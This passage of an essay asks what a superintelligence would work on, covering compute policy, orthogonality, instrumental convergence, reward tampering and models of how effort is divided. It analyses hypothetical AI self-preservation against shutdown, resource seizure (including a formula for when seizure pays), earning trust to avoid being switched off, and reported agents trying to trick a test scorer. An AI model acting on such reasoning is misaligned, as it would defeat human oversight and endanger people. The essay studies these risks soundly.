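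Users also may not be in charge. Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that superintelligence for all will never happen if Meta and a few other companies monopolise the computing power. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 per cent of the world's supply. A company that owns the machines can decide how much computing power free users get, and what happens to them when a paying customer wants more.

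Thayer proposed a second White House accord, to follow the one that developers had signed in September. Under the new accord, each developer would devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. He also wanted President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, towards curing cancer before the end of his term. Thayer argued that a lack of computing power, rather than of ideas, may now be holding back biomedical discovery. Even if he is right, doctors would still have to test the drugs. A trial that started in late 2026 and followed its patients for five years would end in 2031, more than two years after Trump's term.

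Thayer expected the outside evaluators already placed inside the companies to check compliance with the 75 per cent floor, which could be harder than he suggests. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, including the type of work, the user and the model, and publish the totals. They think a basic version of this would leave too many loopholes to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In their invented example, a company under no restrictions spends 66 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. Under restrictions, that falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to customers. The example shows that a developer could cut its capabilities research sharply and still miss Thayer's floor, because some computing power goes to work that neither serves customers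 nor makes the models more capable, such as monitoring them for misuse.

The largest public commitment of computing power to science that autumn was to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reported that eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Meta was not one of them, although Zuckerberg and his wife have separately funded medical research for a decade, with the stated aim of curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century.

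The pledges are computing credits and software tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the White House did not say over what period they would be delivered or how it calculated their dollar value. Even at face value, Anthropic's $150 million share would cover less than a day and a half of its spending on computing and infrastructure, which Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

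The programme covers energy, space and other research as well as health. On the day of the pledges, the Department of Energy also announced $159 million for twelve Genesis projects, and MeriTalk lists their fields as fusion, quantum computing, chip design and scientific software. The government and eleven companies included health alongside physics and engineering among the problems they chose for AI to work on, but they did not name hunger.

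### The case for research on AI first

Thayer wrote that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. Developers can reply that building better models should come first because they speed up everything else, including medicine. For years, DeepMind described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. A company that stopped research in 2024 to serve more customers would still be offering its 2024 models, which could not have settled the Navier–Stokes problem and would be less useful to a biologist.

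This is a reasonable case for some delay, and how much depends on a calculation about how an optimiser divides its effort. But the argument has no stopping point. If another year of research would always make the system better, the same reasoning would justify another year each time, and patients would keep waiting. Competition adds to the problem, because the first company to move its chips to medicine risks falling behind those that don't. OpenAI did shift towards inference between 2024 and 2025, but that could reflect growing customer demand rather than a decision that the time for research had passed.

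Wang's November post also weakens the case. He argued that AI already has the raw intelligence to outperform people in every field, and mostly lacks domain knowledge, context and practical know-how. If so, medicine may now gain more from putting existing models into laboratories and hospitals than from building cleverer ones. Wang was defending his own company's position, so his word should not settle the matter. Still, if patients most needed research on intelligence, it would be odd for the head of a superintelligence laboratory to say this.

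### Customers and the hungry

Both Zuckerberg and Thayer treat computing power as well used when it serves people outside the company. Under Thayer's floor, an hour spent writing advertisements for a bank would count as much as an hour spent on a malaria vaccine. When demand exceeds supply, companies that sell computing power have reason to sell it to whoever pays the most, and the people with the greatest needs can usually pay the least.

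For several years, drug companies served their customers while poor people in rural Africa died of sleeping sickness, which the drug eflornithine can cure. Its manufacturer had stopped producing it for these patients in the 1990s because there was no profit in it. Companies had a reason to make the drug again when it proved useful in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. After campaigning by Médecins Sans Frontières, the manufacturer agreed in 2001 to donate supplies for patients with sleeping sickness.

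A free AI model could tell a farmer which disease is attacking her cassava, or help a nurse who has no doctor to call. But if the farmer can't afford healthy plants, the advice won't feed her family unless someone else pays for them. Governments and charities do pay for such things, and a superintelligence might help each donation achieve much more. The prediction that its makers would put it to work on hunger therefore depends on someone who can afford the computing power choosing to use it for people who can't.

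### A system that only answers questions

This view assumes that the system would do the work its makers choose. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on modern AI, doubts that developers can count on this with superintelligent agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

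The probability it gives to an answer is an average over the theories, weighted by how likely each one is in the light of the data:

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data).

Suppose researchers ask whether a new drug will work against a resistant parasite, and the system has two theories of how the resistance arises. It gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The drug would work with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The researchers could then ask which experiment would best tell the two theories apart, and decide whether to run it. The system would have no preference about whether they ran it, or about whether their next question was about disease or prime numbers.

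People alone would set the priorities of such a system, as the makers' view requires. That would not make the priorities any better, since a cosmetics company could ask it questions as easily as a malaria clinic could. People would also have to be careful to keep it free of goals. Anyone with access could write a short program that asks the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. Together, the program and the system would be an agent pursuing whatever goal that person had typed in.

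## The view that it would follow goals that serve neither

A superintelligence might pursue something that neither its makers nor any mathematician cares about. People who expect this usually rely on two claims that Bostrom set out together in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. If both are true, people can't work out what such a system would want just from knowing that it is intelligent, but they can make a fair guess at what it would do first.

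### Why intelligence might not settle the goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A system can apply that skill to almost any goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible system. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

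He finds some support in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn everything there is to know about people and still have no wish to help them. But the thesis could still hold even if Hume was wrong. A system might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. It might also work so differently from a brain that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

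The thesis may be hard to accept partly because the only highly intelligent beings we have met are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but Bostrom points out that their brains were nearly identical and their minds would be close together in the space of all possible minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noted that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently hadn't asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Someone who expects a superintelligence to care about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians do may be making the same mistake.

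All of this concerns which minds are possible. Predicting that a real superintelligence would have strange goals also requires a reason to think its makers would fail to give it the goals they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on their book's website. They argue that present methods can produce a huge variety of final goals that researchers cannot predict or shape very well. They expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free.

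In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) sketches how this might happen. Researchers reward agents for completing a wide range of tasks, and the agents come to value things that went along with the reward in training, such as staying alive, gaining resources or forming coalitions with other AIs. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific. One cannot tell from the orthogonality thesis whether training would go wrong in this way, because that is a question about engineering.

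### From almost any goal to the same few means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the convergence argument in 2008. He held that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Few people have a drive to fill out a tax return, but most file one because trouble with the authorities would interfere with other things they want.

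Suppose a system's only final goal is to keep an exact count of the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The counting would stop if someone switched the system off or if its programmers gave it a different goal, so it has reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death. Greater intelligence would help it design a better counting method, and better technology would give it faster scanners. It would need metal and energy to build the scanners, and more of both to replace them when the tide moved the sand. The system therefore has reason to seek survival, research and resources, even though none of them is part of its final goal.

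There are exceptions. A system might change its goals to win a partner's trust, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify this. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence with no rivals to keep gathering resources even after it has enough computers to run on, because he thinks gathering more will come to require very little effort. By launching one probe that could copy itself, the system might eventually collect the resources of much of the observable universe. Even a tiny benefit would then justify the effort. A system that cared only about what happened on its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers for planning how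 to use the planet better.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the system would not want people to build a second superintelligence, because it might then have to share. It would also prefer quick plans, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. The system would not need to hate people to act this way, but it would need to be able to win. Bostrom acknowledges that the reasoning becomes much less clear if other agents of similar power exist or have already claimed the resources.

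Turner gave the argument a mathematical form using Markov decision processes, simplified models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. He proved that in a range of these models, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent running and keeps its options open.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so in three cases out of four the agent does better by staying on. If staying on gave it a choice of 999 outcomes, it would do better in 999 cases out of 1,000.

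Turner extended the result to agents that choose imperfectly, and he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system reason to take over the world. But "most" refers to the number of possible goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. A developer could try to train a system for which shutting down on request always scored highest. The theorems show how many goals such a developer has to avoid, but not how hard it is to avoid them.

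### What such a system would work on

If the argument is right, a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would probably do a great deal of hard physics and engineering, because faster computers, cheaper energy and better spacecraft would help with almost any goal, including counting grains of sand. For a while it could seem to value science for its own sake, but it would skip any conjecture that didn't serve its goals.

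Human disease would be a practical problem for the system because early on it might depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and an epidemic could interrupt both. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this as a risk it would want to remove. It could vaccinate the workers or build power stations that don't need workers. In the long run it would have reason to prefer the second, because that would also make it harder for people to switch it off.

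Such a system might also cure diseases to earn money or trust. A government that had just watched a system end malaria would be reluctant to shut it down. A record of useful medical work would therefore be weak evidence that the system had human health as a final goal. Bostrom warns that a machine built to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as doing so produced the most digits. If it expected more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

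A system with such goals would have even less to gain from working on hunger. Once it no longer needed human labour, it would gain nothing by feeding people, and farmland would be useful to it for solar panels.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the solar system

In the best-known example of how a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous, an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In an older example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system, including the people in it, into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible.

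The idea may have started with Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful supercomputers, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in the 2003 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

Yudkowsky had already published a version in which the AI used up the whole solar system, under the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry, lists Minsky only as a possible source. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) credits Minsky with the solar-system version, so the two versions seem to have merged in retelling. In Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI also converts the solar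 system, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer.

Fox observes in the reference entry *Computronium* that pursuing a mathematical goal consists entirely of computation. A paperclip factory has to divide its metal between computers and paperclips, but a system whose only goal is a proof could use all of it for computers.

Turner explains the machine's behaviour as the result of a search for the plan with the highest probability of proving the conjecture. Any land, energy or metal it leaves to people could have gone into more computers, which would have raised that probability a little. The machine may accurately predict that people would object, but it doesn't count their objections when it scores plans.

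The machine would still have to consider whether people could stop it. Let *p* be its probability of finding a proof on the hardware its owners provide, and *s* its probability if it successfully seizes the solar system. Let *f* be the chance that the seizure fails and people switch the machine off before it has proved anything. It does better by trying if

(1 − *f*) × *s* > *p*, which is the same as *f* < 1 − *p*/*s*.

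If *p* is 99 per cent and *s* is 99.9 per cent, the machine should try whenever its chance of failure is below about 0.9 per cent. A machine that behaves well while it is weak would therefore become lethal once it was strong enough to be nearly sure of winning. If the problem is so hard that *p* is only 20 per cent and *s* is 90 per cent, the machine should accept up to a 78 per cent chance of failure. Difficulty therefore matters for a task with an end, such as finding one proof, but much less for computing pi, because there are always more digits to compute.

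Finding a proof might not end the danger. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain of success. A machine that had found a proof could keep checking it for the same reason. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* reaches a different conclusion about a goal that no later event can undo. Once the machine has achieved such a goal, no action is better than any other, and Yudkowsky thought it might fall idle, carry on with some leftover instrumental goal or act at random. The two accounts differ because Bostrom's machine is never quite certain that it has finished.

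In 2001, Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would cause the catastrophe by asking for a proof. An AI whose final goal was to help people would be working on the hypothesis as a favour to somebody, and if it was clever enough to dismantle the solar system, it would notice that killing that person would defeat the purpose. The danger arose if an AI's designers made the proof itself the final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". Turner accepts that designers would probably not choose so narrow an objective, but he thinks most other objectives would lead to much the same outcome. And if training produces final goals in ways that nobody intended, the designers' good sense may not prevent the catastrophe.

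In November 2026, a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof without any machine seizing resources to do it. Yudkowsky was still alarmed. Understanding AI quoted him as calling the result the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

The proof shows that the problem needed far less hardware than the story assumes. In the terms used above, *p* turned out to be high on ordinary computers, so taking over the Earth would have gained very little. The proof also shows that an AI system can do mathematics of this difficulty without behaving like the machine in the story. But the thought experiment is about a system that values the proof as a final goal and is able to take over the Earth. Claude was working with a mathematician, and nobody has shown that either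 was true of it. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and were satisfied, but all the programs could conceivably share a bug, so a machine whose only goal was a correct proof might still have had a reason to check again.

### Whether a wiser mind would care about suffering

Many people find it hard to believe that a vastly superior mind would devote itself to paperclips or sand. They think a being that understood more than people do would see that suffering is bad and want to end it. If they are right, a superintelligence would turn to disease and hunger without anyone telling it to, whatever goal it started with.

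Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, made a popular version of this argument in Arab News in autumn 2026. He thinks the most intelligent people also tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful, because they more readily see how doing harm hurts both the victims and themselves. Humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict, so they may wrongly expect a machine to share their desire to dominate. He does not claim to know that a superintelligence would be kind, and he accepts that catastrophe is possible.

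Rafizadeh's point about evolution also weakens his own argument, because compassion evolved too. If a machine need not inherit cruelty, it need not inherit kindness either. He says he is not using "intelligence" in the traditional sense, and his own sense seems to include some of the kindness he hopes intelligence will produce. He also suggests that cruelty and domination may be inefficient. That might give a machine a reason to avoid fighting people who could fight back, but it would not give the machine a reason to treat their malaria.

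Moral realists, who believe that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on anyone's opinion, can make a stronger case. If one such fact is that suffering is bad, a mind that knew all the facts would know that one too. The philosopher Tim Mulgan considered whether such a mind would then act differently in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015). He contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant. As he describes them, Kant's followers think that gaining knowledge should change what one wants and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge.

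A reader complained that this was unfair to both philosophers, because Hume knew that facts can change desires. Someone who wants gin and learns that the glass contains petrol no longer wants to drink from it. But that person still wants gin. Learning about the petrol changed only an instrumental goal, and the disagreement that matters here is about whether knowledge could change a final one.

Mulgan grants that Hume's view seems reasonable for machines. It would be strange if systems that began by trading shares, winning at chess and proving theorems all came to want the same things. But he describes how this might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe completely, a superintelligence might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of values, and the discovery might transform the desires of any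 rational being that made it. He argues that people cannot rule this out until they understand the universe themselves.

Even this might not help the sick. Mulgan warns that the God might not care about human beings, or that the purpose might not involve them. A system carefully designed to be friendly could then conclude that people do not matter and reluctantly set them aside for something higher.

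Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, that a system can know what is good without being moved to do it. They return to their example of a machine that wants only titanium cubes. The machine can understand happiness and why humans seek it, and it misses no fact about the world. It does not steer towards happiness because it is correctly working out which action leads to the most cubes, rather than answering a moral question wrongly.

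Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that the feeling that happiness is valuable in itself is only a fact about how humans see the world. A moral realist would reject that, but the reply doesn't depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He compares it to an imaginary man described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around this preference.

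A moral realist can object that Bostrom's argument succeeds only because he chose a convenient definition. His superintelligence exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is surely one of them. A mind that understood physics perfectly but did not see that pain is bad would have a large gap in its understanding, and the original claim was about a mind that understood more than people do. The gap would also need explaining, because reasoning well means changing one's mind when given a good reason, and it would be odd if a system could always do this with its beliefs but never with its aims.

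Training could make a system responsive to good reasons in physics but not to moral reasons. A system that ignores good reasons in physics will fail at a great many tasks, so training will tend to correct it, but one that ignores moral reasons will fail only where somebody has made success depend on them. Moral realists may be right that such a system would not deserve to be called wise, but people would still have to live with it.

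A machine might even avoid learning about morality. If moral knowledge did change final goals, a cube-maker that foresaw this would expect to make fewer cubes if it gained that knowledge, and Bostrom notes that an agent can have reasons to prefer ignorance. The kind of convergence that Mulgan describes could then happen only if the machine failed to foresee it. That is possible, since nobody can foresee everything about a future discovery, but it gives people with malaria little reason for hope. It would also help them only if the moral facts favoured people.

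### Building the care in

Geoffrey Hinton, who did foundational work on neural networks, has made a proposal that sounds similar but starts from the opposite assumption, that intelligence alone might not lead AI systems to value human well-being. As Rafizadeh reports it, Hinton wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into these systems, so that they value human well-being as a mother values her child's, even though the child is far less capable.

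This is a hopeful use of the orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal can go with great intelligence, caring about people can too. The pressure to preserve final goals would also help, because a system that cared about people would resist changes that might make it stop. It would presumably work on disease and hunger, since mothers feed their children and take them to the doctor. But developers would need a reliable way to instil a chosen goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't have one. They would also need to make the system care about more people than a mother typically does. Many mothers love their own children far more than other people's, and a system with the same instinct might be devoted to a few people and do little for the rest.

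### A system that changes its own score

A superintelligence might also stop working on any problem. Menezes argues that any superintelligence people design will eventually discover how to change the standard it uses to score its actions. This is a form of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its score or reward instead of earning it.

He uses a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid. A program gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point for each move. In his example the shortest solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. He then lets the program rewrite the scoring rule so that every position is worth infinity. No solution can score higher than that, so the program rewrites the rule and leaves the tiles where they are. It would do the same if the task were curing cancer or proving a theorem.

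Menezes thinks safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence can by definition get past any protection a human could design. That does not follow, because a system can greatly exceed people at everything and still be unable to escape some positions, just as a chess champion who starts without her queen and rooks will lose to a decent player.

Menezes's argument also depends on how the program compares its options. The titanium cube machine would not rewrite its goal, because doing so would not lead to more cubes. Menezes's program instead rates a change by the number the new rule will produce. People could build either kind of system, and they might not know which they had built.

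In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This is evidence that present systems try to trick a scorer, but it does not show that a superintelligence would rewrite its own goals.

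An idle superintelligence might still be dangerous. If it collected its reward moment by moment, it would get more reward the longer it ran, so it could have reason to guard its computer and secure a supply of energy, even though it no longer pursued the task. The program in the puzzle loses nothing if someone switches it off, because its rewritten rule makes every state of the world worth infinity.

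Menezes warns that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process among programs before it learns to rewrite its scoring rule, and that the programs best at persisting would take over. He expects the survivors to put their own persistence above everything else. He concludes that protecting the scoring rule better makes the system more dangerous, because it gives this process more time to happen.

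## How an optimiser divides effort between easy and hard problems

A superintelligence might value both open problems and human needs, whether through its training or on its makers' orders, but that alone would not determine how it spent its time. A system that valued human health a thousand times more than number theory could still work mostly on number theory once further effort could do little more for human health.

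### The rule of equal returns

An optimiser with limited effort should compare problems by marginal return, the extra value from one more unit of effort, rather than by overall importance. Suppose a health ministry has a few spare nurses. The first nurse it sends to a district without a clinic might vaccinate 5,000 children in a year. The fifth might vaccinate only 500, because few unvaccinated children are left. If a nurse could vaccinate 800 in the next district, the fifth nurse should go there. The ministry should keep moving nurses until the last one in each district does about the same amount of good. A district gets nobody if even its first nurse would do less good than that.

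The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied this rule to research, in a passage that the website Textlog put online as *Economy of Research* (2004). He advised starting with the study that gives the highest return and continuing until starting another would give as much. The researcher should then pursue both, keeping their returns equal, until a third would give as much, and so on. Peirce assumed that as knowledge of a subject grows, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. Some subjects may therefore not be worth studying at all. He had published an economic model of how to choose research projects in 1879. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one can make a case that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

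### An easy problem and a hard one

The following model is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Each problem has a weight *w*, which is its value to the system, and a difficulty *d*. Effort *x* on the problem yields

*w*(1 − e^(−*x*/*d*)).

The yield rises quickly at first and then levels off. Effort equal to *d* brings in 63 per cent of the value, and 4.6 times *d* brings in 99 per cent. Researchers who study searches for hidden objects use the same curve. In a model by Iida (1984), it gives the chance of finding a target after a given amount of effort, if the target is in the box being searched.

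The marginal return is (*w*/*d*)e^(−*x*/*d*), which starts at *w*/*d* and falls as effort accumulates. The system therefore begins with the problem that has the highest *w*/*d*, and later spreads its effort to keep the marginal returns equal.

Suppose human needs and a frontier problem both have a weight of 1, but human needs have a difficulty of 1 and the frontier problem has a difficulty of 100. The marginal return on human needs starts at 1, a hundred times that on the frontier problem. The system therefore puts all its effort into human needs until their marginal return falls to 0.01, which takes 4.6 units of effort. By then it has met 99 per cent of those needs, and it starts to divide its effort between the two.

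| Total effort | Spent on human needs | Spent on the frontier problem | Human needs met | Frontier problem solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 99.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 99.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 985.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 units of effort, the system spends almost 99 per cent on the hard problem, even though it values both problems equally and meets human needs first.

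### When people count for very little

If the weight on human needs falls to one millionth, the frontier problem starts with a return of 0.01 and human needs with 0.000001, so the system works on the frontier problem first. It spends nothing on human needs until it has put about 921 units into the frontier problem. With a budget of 1,000 units, it spends about 0.8 of a unit on human needs, which meets 54 per cent of them. With 1,500 units, it meets more than 99 per cent. A system with a large enough budget can therefore do a great deal for people it hardly values, provided that the returns on its other work eventually fall low enough.

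Some work, such as computing digits of pi, never runs out. Suppose a system can divide its effort between that and human needs, and every unit of effort on pi returns 0.01, however many came before. If human needs have a weight of 1, the system puts 4.6 units of effort into them and meets 99 per cent before turning to pi. At a weight of 0.02 it meets half of them. At a weight of 0.01 or less, such as one millionth, it puts no effort into them, however large its budget.

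If human needs have no weight at all, they get nothing against either alternative, unless meeting them is a means to something else.

When every goal can be finished and effort is plentiful, difficulty determines only which problem comes first and how much effort each one takes. It can affect the outcome when effort is scarce or a competing goal is endless. For example, a disease 200 times as hard as ordinary human needs, with a weight of 1, would start with a return of 0.005, and the system would compute digits of pi instead. Whether it meets needs that people already know how to meet depends on how much weight those needs have and whether its other goals ever leave any effort for them.

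### Whether the other goals would run out

A satiable goal can be fully or almost fully met with limited resources. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have only satiable goals. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they compare a diver's need for oxygen with the wish to make the world better. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface but won't stockpile air after getting there. The wish to improve the world has no such limit, so a person with both desires can always use more resources.

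Some researchers think an AI with many complicated goals would probably have at least one it could never finish. Even after achieving a goal that can be completed, the AI could keep using resources to recheck the result, as in Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, or to defend the result against anyone who might undo it.

This is a good argument that a superintelligence would want more resources, but a weaker one that human needs would go unmet, because the diver still gets the oxygen. If the AI's goals included human needs and gave them reasonable weight, it would mostly meet them before the endless goal took over. Those needs could go unmet if they had tiny or no weight, or if pursuing the endless goal destroyed what people live on, a possibility the model leaves out.

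Developers could try to give AIs goals that can be almost fully satisfied. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training systems to value additional resources less the more they already have. They recommend aiming for the curve 1 − e^(−*αm*), where *m* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. This has the same shape as the curve in the model. If *α* is 0.01, about $461 gives the AI 99 per cent of the value it could ever get from wealth. Such an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this may seem a little silly, but it would make paying the AI not to rebel cheap.

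*Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the payments would fail with an AI that was nearly certain of winning. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that anything like current training could make risk aversion carry over to a superintelligence, a reply on the authors' behalf said they were unsure. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which discusses a related idea, similarly cautions that even AIs whose preferences take few resources to satisfy would be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

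Even if the training worked, an AI that had enough would just stop wanting more. Somebody would still have to use the spare resources to treat the sick, or the AI would need to give the sick at least a little weight.

### Improving itself first

A benevolent system might have a reason to improve itself before helping people, because it could then finish the work sooner. Suppose a task needs 1,000 units of work and the system does one unit a month. Its speed doubles with each month it spends only on improving itself. If it starts the task at once, it needs 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If it first improves itself for nine months, it can do 512 units a month and finish in about two more, or about eleven months in total.

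Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, made the same calculation in 1999 for researchers waiting to buy a faster computer. Their paper is a joke with correct mathematics. Let *N* be the number of months the task would take at today's speed, and let *T* be the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. The best delay is

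*T* ln(*N*/*T*),

and the work then takes a further *T* months. Computers at the time doubled in power every 18 months, which makes *T* about 26 months. Someone with a calculation that would take 41 months could spend a year on the beach, buy a better machine and still finish three months early. For the system that doubles its speed every month, *T* is 1.44 months. It should wait 9.4 months and would finish after 10.9.

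The formula also implies that a task that would take less than *T* at today's speed should start immediately. Even a system that doubled its speed every month should therefore not put off a food delivery that it could make this week.

The developers' case for research before medicine includes no stopping point, but this calculation gives one for a task of fixed size. They should start the task once it would take only *T* at the speed they have reached. Doubling the size of the task adds one doubling time to the best delay. But a system with an endless goal has no fixed task, and it could have reason to keep improving itself for as long as improvement stayed this fast.

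The delay harms some people even when the calculation is right. Suppose the task is to bring clean water to 1,000 villages, and each village takes one unit of work. A system that started at once would reach nine villages in the first nine months. A system that waited would reach none in that time, then overtake the first system's total in about half a day. Nearly everyone would get water sooner because of the delay, but some people in those nine villages would have died of diseases that clean water would have prevented.

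The system could reduce this harm by spending 1 per cent of its effort on the villages throughout the nine months. If its self-improvement slowed in proportion, it would reach about seven villages in that time, most of them in the last two months, and would finish the whole task about three days later. Refusing this trade would be hard to justify to the people without water.

All of this depends on the monthly doubling. If doubling took a year, the best plan would be to wait almost six years and finish after a little more than seven, and many children would die during the wait. Growth can also stop without warning. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same reasoning to scientific computing, points out that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the system stopped improving after four months but kept trying to improve until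 the ninth month, it would waste five months.

Greater intelligence might also not speed up some of the work. If a tenth of a 1,000-unit task can go no faster than one unit a month, perhaps because pipes have to be laid by hand, that part takes 100 months whatever the system does. Waiting nine months to begin it would delay the whole task by nine months. A sensible system would start the slow part on the first day and improve itself while that work continued.

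### How charities compare problems

Donors face a smaller version of this choice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes a method that the funder Coefficient Giving created. Charities often call its three factors importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem already gets. Multiplying the three gives the good done by an extra unit of resources.

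For small changes in effort, this is the marginal return in different clothes. Importance is *w*. If people have already spent *x* on the problem, the share they would solve by a small proportional increase in effort is (*x*/*d*)e^(−*x*/*d*) times that increase, and neglectedness is 1/*x*. The product is

*w* × (*x*/*d*)e^(−*x*/*d*) × 1/*x* = (*w*/*d*)e^(−*x*/*d*).

For example, if 2 units of effort already go to human needs, adding 1 per cent more (0.02 of a unit) meets another 0.27 per cent of those needs, a rate of 13.5 per cent per unit.

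Under the framework, a donor might pass over a problem that is both important and easy. 80,000 Hours cites mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective but which governments and large foundations already support. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work on preventing it directly. But many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, which counts heavily against working on it now.

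Harder work can still be the better choice. Estimates by Max Dalton, summarised by Cotton-Barratt, who studied prioritisation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggest that well-targeted research into neglected diseases could do more good for the money than the best existing programmes that deliver health care directly. A system that cared only about patients might therefore start on some difficult science before it had finished delivering existing medicines.

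An individual donor can give everything to the best cause, because one person's money seldom changes the marginal return by much. A superintelligence with more resources than the world economy would quickly use up the best opportunities and have to move on to others. 80,000 Hours similarly says that large groups of people should mostly spread out over several problems.

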